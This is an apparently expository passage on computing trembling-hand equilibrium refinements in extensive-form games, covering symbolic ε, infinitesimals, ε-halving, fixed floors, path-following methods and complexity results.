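Player 1's expected gain from gambling is positive when the minimum tremble probability ε is above 0.01. Player 1 gambles 98% of the time when ε is 0.02, but only 0.5% of the time when ε is 0.005. An analyst who solved the game with 2% trembles would therefore recommend gambling, even though player 1 doesn't gamble in the limit as ε goes to zero.

An extremely small ε causes a different problem, rounding error. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it rounds 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ to 1. If each of five slips in a row has probability 10⁻⁴, the series has probability 10⁻²⁰, which is lost when the computer adds it to a number near 1. Exact fractions avoid the rounding but can become very long.

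The threshold is easy to find in the gambling game. In larger games, the analyst has to solve many equations at once, and the resulting expressions can contain products of many payoffs. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, give a value that is always small enough in their method for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss:

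ε* = 1 / (2n^(n+1) V^(2n+1)).

Here n is the number of equations in the problem and V is the largest absolute value of any number in it. Even with n = 10 and V = 10, ε* is 5 × 10⁻³³. Miltersen and Sørensen call the method based on this value "quite impractical".

All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected payoffs, but refining them is useful because they can differ greatly in how they respond to an opponent's mistake. Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer noticed this in 1997 when they computed equilibrium strategies. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy and expects to win $1 might get a chance to win $10,000 because the opponent blunders, and may still take only the $1.

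### Treating ε as a symbol

Miltersen and Sørensen's more practical method never assigns ε a numerical value. It uses the sequence form, which describes a strategy by the probabilities of a player's sequences of moves. The floors for quasi-perfect equilibrium use the same description. A player never has more sequences than the tree has nodes, while the number of complete plans can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

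The sequence probabilities obey linear equations. With two players, the expected payoff is

Σ x(s) A(s, t) y(t), summing over player 1's sequences s and player 2's sequences t.

A(s, t) is the payoff when sequences s and t together end the game, weighted by the probabilities of nature's moves, and is zero for other pairs. The expected payoff is linear in each player's sequence probabilities, whereas with behaviour strategies it can contain products of the same player's action probabilities.

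In the perturbed game, let k(s) be the floor on sequence s and u(s) the amount player 1 gives up by making the last move in s instead of the best one. In equilibrium,

x(s) ≥ k(s), u(s) ≥ 0 and u(s) × (x(s) − k(s)) = 0.

So either a sequence is at its floor or playing it loses no payoff. Together with the same conditions for player 2, this is a linear complementarity problem. Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel had already solved the version without trembles using Lemke's algorithm, which changes one variable at a time and repeatedly finds the smallest of several numbers.

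When the algorithm treats ε as a symbol, those numbers become polynomials, and it compares their coefficients starting with the lowest power of ε. For all sufficiently small ε, 1,000ε² is less than ε, and 2 + ε is less than 2 + 3ε. In the gambling game, 100ε − 1 is negative because its lowest-power term is −1, so player 1 should stop. Ties could make the algorithm loop forever, so Miltersen and Sørensen break them by adding terms in higher powers of ε, which are too small to affect any other comparison.

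The algorithm gives each sequence's probability as a polynomial in ε. To find the probability of the last move in a sequence, the analyst must divide the sequence's probability by that of the sequence it extends before letting ε go to zero. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) shows why the order matters, using the one-player game where the player can take 1 immediately or continue and choose between 1 and 0. In the perturbed game, the player continues with probability ε/(1 + ε), and continues and then chooses 1 with probability ε/(1 + ε)². Both probabilities go to zero, so dividing their limits would leave the probability of the second choice undefined. Dividing first gives a probability of 1/(1 + ε) for choosing 1 after continuing, which goes to 1 as ε goes to zero.

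Miltersen and Sørensen's floors lead to quasi-perfect equilibria. Selten's floors on actions lead to perfect equilibria, and Farina and Gatti (2017), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, show how to express them in the sequence form. If action a follows sequence s, the condition is

x(sa) ≥ εx(s).

The floor on a sequence now depends on another of the player's own probabilities. In Miltersen and Sørensen's problem, ε appears only in the constant terms, whereas here it also multiplies the variables. For any fixed ε, the conditions remain linear, so Lemke's algorithm still works.

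Farina and Gatti then calculate a numerical ε that is guaranteed to be small enough. Their calculation relies on the fact that a polynomial a₀ + a₁ε + a₂ε² + … has the same sign as a₀ as long as ε is at most

|a₀| / (|a₀| + the largest |aᵢ|).

For 100ε − 1, the bound is 1/101, just below the true threshold of 1/100. It is usually much more conservative in large games because it has to cover every expression that might arise.

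### Trembles smaller than any positive number

The symbol ε behaves like an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. Halpern (2009), in *A nonstandard characterization of sequential equilibrium, perfect equilibrium, and proper equilibrium*, uses infinitesimals to replace a sequence of trembles with a single strategy profile. Mathematical logic guarantees that some number systems contain infinitesimals and otherwise obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

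Let b be the profile being tested, and let b′ be a fully mixed profile whose probabilities differ from those of b only by infinitesimals. Halpern proves that b is the strategy part of a sequential equilibrium exactly when, for some b′, no player at any information set could gain more than an infinitesimal by deviating from b′. For a perfect equilibrium, b itself must be an exact best reply to b′ at every information set. In the simultaneous entry game, (Out, Fight) meets the condition for sequential equilibrium but not for perfect equilibrium, because an infinitesimal chance of entry makes fighting infinitesimally worse.

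Infinitesimals also make beliefs easy to calculate. In the game where players 1 and 2 each choose Stay or Move and player 3 learns only that someone moved, suppose player 1 moves by mistake with probability 2ε and player 2 with probability ε. The probability that someone moved is 3ε − 2ε². Player 3 therefore believes that

- only player 1 moved with probability (2 − 2ε)/(3 − 2ε),
- only player 2 moved with probability (1 − 2ε)/(3 − 2ε),
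- both moved with probability 2ε/(3 − 2ε).

The nearest real numbers are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

A lexicographic calculation gives the same result by keeping only the leading terms. We write cε^k as the pair (c, k) and call k its level. To multiply two pairs, we multiply the coefficients and add the levels. Player 1's slip is (2, 1), player 2's slip is (1, 1), and staying is (1, 0) for either player. So "only player 1 moved" is (2, 1), "only player 2 moved" is (1, 1), and "both moved" is (2, 2). Only the events at the lowest level matter, and their coefficients give a belief of 2/3 that only player 1 moved and 1/3 that only player 2 moved.

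These pairs are enough to find the beliefs in a sequential equilibrium, but not to test whether an equilibrium is perfect. In the simultaneous entry game, if the entrant comes in with probability ε, the incumbent's payoffs of 2 − 3ε from fighting and 2 − ε from accommodating have the same leading term, so we need the next term to compare them. If we keep all the terms, we lose little by using infinitesimals instead of sequences. Gatti and colleagues recount Peter Hammond's 1994 result that ranked lists of theories and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent ways of describing trembles.

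Halpern questions his own approach by asking why players' beliefs should come from one particular b′ when many profiles are infinitesimally close to b. He suggests treating b′ as the true equilibrium and b as its closest approximation in ordinary numbers. That removes the gap between what players do and what others believe they do, but still doesn't determine which slips are more likely.

### Halving ε until the answer stops changing

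Keeping ε as a symbol turned out to be slow. In *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) instead try numerical values of ε and check whether each is small enough. Their method applies to two-player zero-sum games, which reduce to linear programs, the problems of maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. They call a linear program "trembling" if its coefficients are polynomials in ε.

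A solution to a linear program has a basis, the set of variables determined by solving the equations after setting all the others to zero. Farina and colleagues call a basis stable if it remains optimal for every sufficiently small ε. Once they find a stable basis, they can write the solution as a function of ε and take its limit exactly.

To test whether a basis is optimal, the algorithm expands each quantity that must be nonnegative in powers of ε. When ε is small enough, each quantity has the same sign as its first nonzero coefficient. If any of these coefficients is negative, the algorithm halves ε and solves the program again.

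In the gambling game, this procedure might start at ε = 0.1, where gambling is worth 9. This solution fails the check and is not stable, because gambling is worth 100ε − 1, which is negative for tiny ε. Gambling is still profitable after halving ε to 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. At 0.00625, stopping is better and passes the check, so the fifth solution gives the right limit even though ε is still quite large.

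Farina and colleagues tested the method on Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and on Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with one private card per player and one shared card. The table below shows how long different methods took to find a quasi-perfect equilibrium, with the time for a Nash equilibrium for comparison.

| Game | Nodes | Nash equilibrium | Symbolic ε | One value of ε guaranteed to be safe | Repeated halving |
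|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 1,936 | 0.06 seconds | 36 minutes | 37 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 9,376 | 0.4 seconds | over 6 hours | 28 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 55,216 | 5 seconds | over 6 hours | over 6 hours | 52 seconds |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 54,421 | 1 minute | over 6 hours | over 6 hours | 3.4 minutes |

With five ranks, the value of ε guaranteed to be small enough was about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³, but the halving method could stop at 1/2,560. Reaching the guaranteed value by halving would have taken almost 20,000 steps. Perfect equilibria can take longer to find because ε multiplies the variables. Finding one for Leduc poker with nine ranks took about 23 minutes.

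Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, adapt the method to games with any number of players and a mediator who privately recommends an action whenever a player has to move. Players may slip when following the recommendations. The linear program has exponentially many variables, but Marchesi and Gatti can still find a perfect equilibrium of this kind in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the game's size.

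### Accepting a fixed floor

Solving a linear program becomes impractical for very large games. Methods for finding Nash equilibria in such games usually improve the players' strategies a little on each pass through the game tree. In 2017, Kroer and colleagues adapted one of these methods to a game where every action has the same fixed minimum probability.

Experiments on Leduc poker with five ranks tested floors on action probabilities from 0.001 to 0.1. They measured how much a player could gain by changing strategy after reaching each information set. The largest gain was about a hundred times smaller with the floors than with two standard Nash methods. Floors of 0.005 to 0.01 worked best. With 0.001, play at rarely reached information sets improved slowly, while 0.05 and 0.1 forced players to make too many bad moves. For instance, a floor of 0.1 on an action that loses 10 chips costs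 the player 1 chip on average.

The floors hardly slowed progress towards a Nash equilibrium at first, but because ε was fixed, the amount players could gain by changing strategy in the original game eventually stopped falling. Kroer and colleagues suggested lowering the floor during the calculation. Farina and colleagues later stressed that methods with a fixed floor aren't guaranteed to approximate an actual perfect equilibrium. The gambling game shows why, since a floor of 0.02 makes player 1 gamble almost every time, however accurately we solve the game with that floor.

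Evidence is mixed on how much refinements help against opponents who make mistakes. Farina and colleagues cite a 2014 study of two small poker games and two models of mistakes, in which equilibria that merely avoid dominated strategies did as well as quasi-perfect ones. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, cite three papers from 2018 to 2026 as showing that refinements produce better strategies in practice. These findings are compatible because a refinement helps only if opponents make mistakes that an ordinary equilibrium strategy fails to exploit.

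Later refinements specify whose mistakes matter. According to Ganzfried, one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium (2021) assumes that only the opponent trembles, and observable perfect equilibrium (2023) includes only mistakes that players can publicly observe. Both can be computed in polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games.

### Following a smooth path

With fixed floors on the probabilities of actions, a player's behaviour can jump when ε crosses a threshold. Path-following methods smooth out these jumps by adding a term to each player's payoff that keeps every probability positive, then gradually removing that term.

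A simplified version of the gambling game shows how this works. Let q be the probability that player 2 pays after a gamble. Player 2's expected payoff is then 1 − 100q. We add t[log q + log(1 − q)], where t > 0. The added term falls without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so player 2 always chooses something in between. The best choice satisfies

100 = t[1/q − 1/(1 − q)],

so q is close to t/100 when t is small. We do the same for player 1, whose choice now changes smoothly.

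| t | Chance that player 2 pays after a gamble | Chance that player 1 gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

A computer can use the solution at one value of t as the starting point for the next. In this example the method doesn't require the threshold, and the successive solutions show player 1's behaviour settling down as t falls.

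*A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* uses an entropy term, which also rewards mixing, to follow such a path to a sequential equilibrium. Theodore Turocy's earlier method followed a path of logistic responses, in which better actions are more likely but never certain. The 2025 paper says that Turocy's method can have difficulty reaching the desired accuracy, and reports that its own method performed efficiently in numerical experiments.

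Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, do the same for normal-form proper equilibrium, with one method based on logarithms and another on entropy. They prove that both methods lead to a proper equilibrium from any starting point where every sequence has positive probability. This proof doesn't guarantee that the methods are fast, though their experiments support the methods' efficiency.

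Proper equilibrium is harder to compute because the size of each tremble depends on how bad the mistake is. With three actions ranked from best to worst, a standard construction gives them probabilities proportional to 1, ε and ε². At ε = 0.1, these are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The analyst doesn't know the ranking beforehand, so a player may use any ordering of the three probabilities or any average of the orderings. These choices form a set called a permutahedron, and the player's best choice from it gives better actions higher probabilities.

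This construction becomes unmanageable when it ranks complete plans. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a player makes d yes-or-no choices, and wrong answers reduce the payoff by 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(d−1). All 2^d plans then have different payoffs. With d = 10 and ε = 1/2, the wrong answer with the largest loss must have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵¹. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank the player's sequences instead of complete plans.

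### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, computers can find all the main refinements in polynomial time. Miltersen and Sørensen showed this for sequential equilibrium in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (2006), and for normal-form proper equilibrium in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (2007). In November 2026, Ganzfried extended the result to proper equilibrium of the agent normal form, where a player ranks the actions at each information set and accounts for their own later mistakes. He computes the limit exactly but has not yet developed an efficient implementation.

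Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with arbitrary payoffs is PPAD-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems. Finding a perfect or quasi-perfect equilibrium is also PPAD-complete. Hansen and Lund showed the same for quasi-proper equilibrium, a stricter refinement, in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021). Zhang and colleagues did so for normal-form proper equilibrium in February 2026, settling a question that had been open for almost two decades.

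With three or more players, equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, so the usual task is to find a point close to an exact equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove that this task is FIXPₐ-complete for normal-form proper equilibrium, as was already known for Nash equilibrium. FIXPₐ is the class of problems that reduce to approximating a fixed point of a continuous function. Being close to an equilibrium is a stricter requirement than making every possible gain from deviating small, which is not enough, as the empty threat showed.

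Requiring a refinement therefore does not move the problem into a harder class in game trees, but Zhang and colleagues show that it can in polytope games, where a player's strategies are the points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Player 1's plans represent ways of dividing the numbers, except for one benchmark plan. If an equal division exists, it gives player 1 slightly more than the benchmark, so slips to it are much more likely than slips to the benchmark. Player 2's best reply depends on which slip is more likely, so one can tell from any proper equilibrium whether an equal division exists. Finding a proper equilibrium is therefore NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems.

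Checking a given equilibrium can be harder than finding one. Polynomial-time tests exist for sequential equilibrium with any number of players and, by Gatti and colleagues' results, for every quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game. With three or more players, checking whether a profile is quasi-perfect is hard. Checking whether a profile is proper is NP-hard even with two players, because the profile doesn't include the trembles that lead to it.
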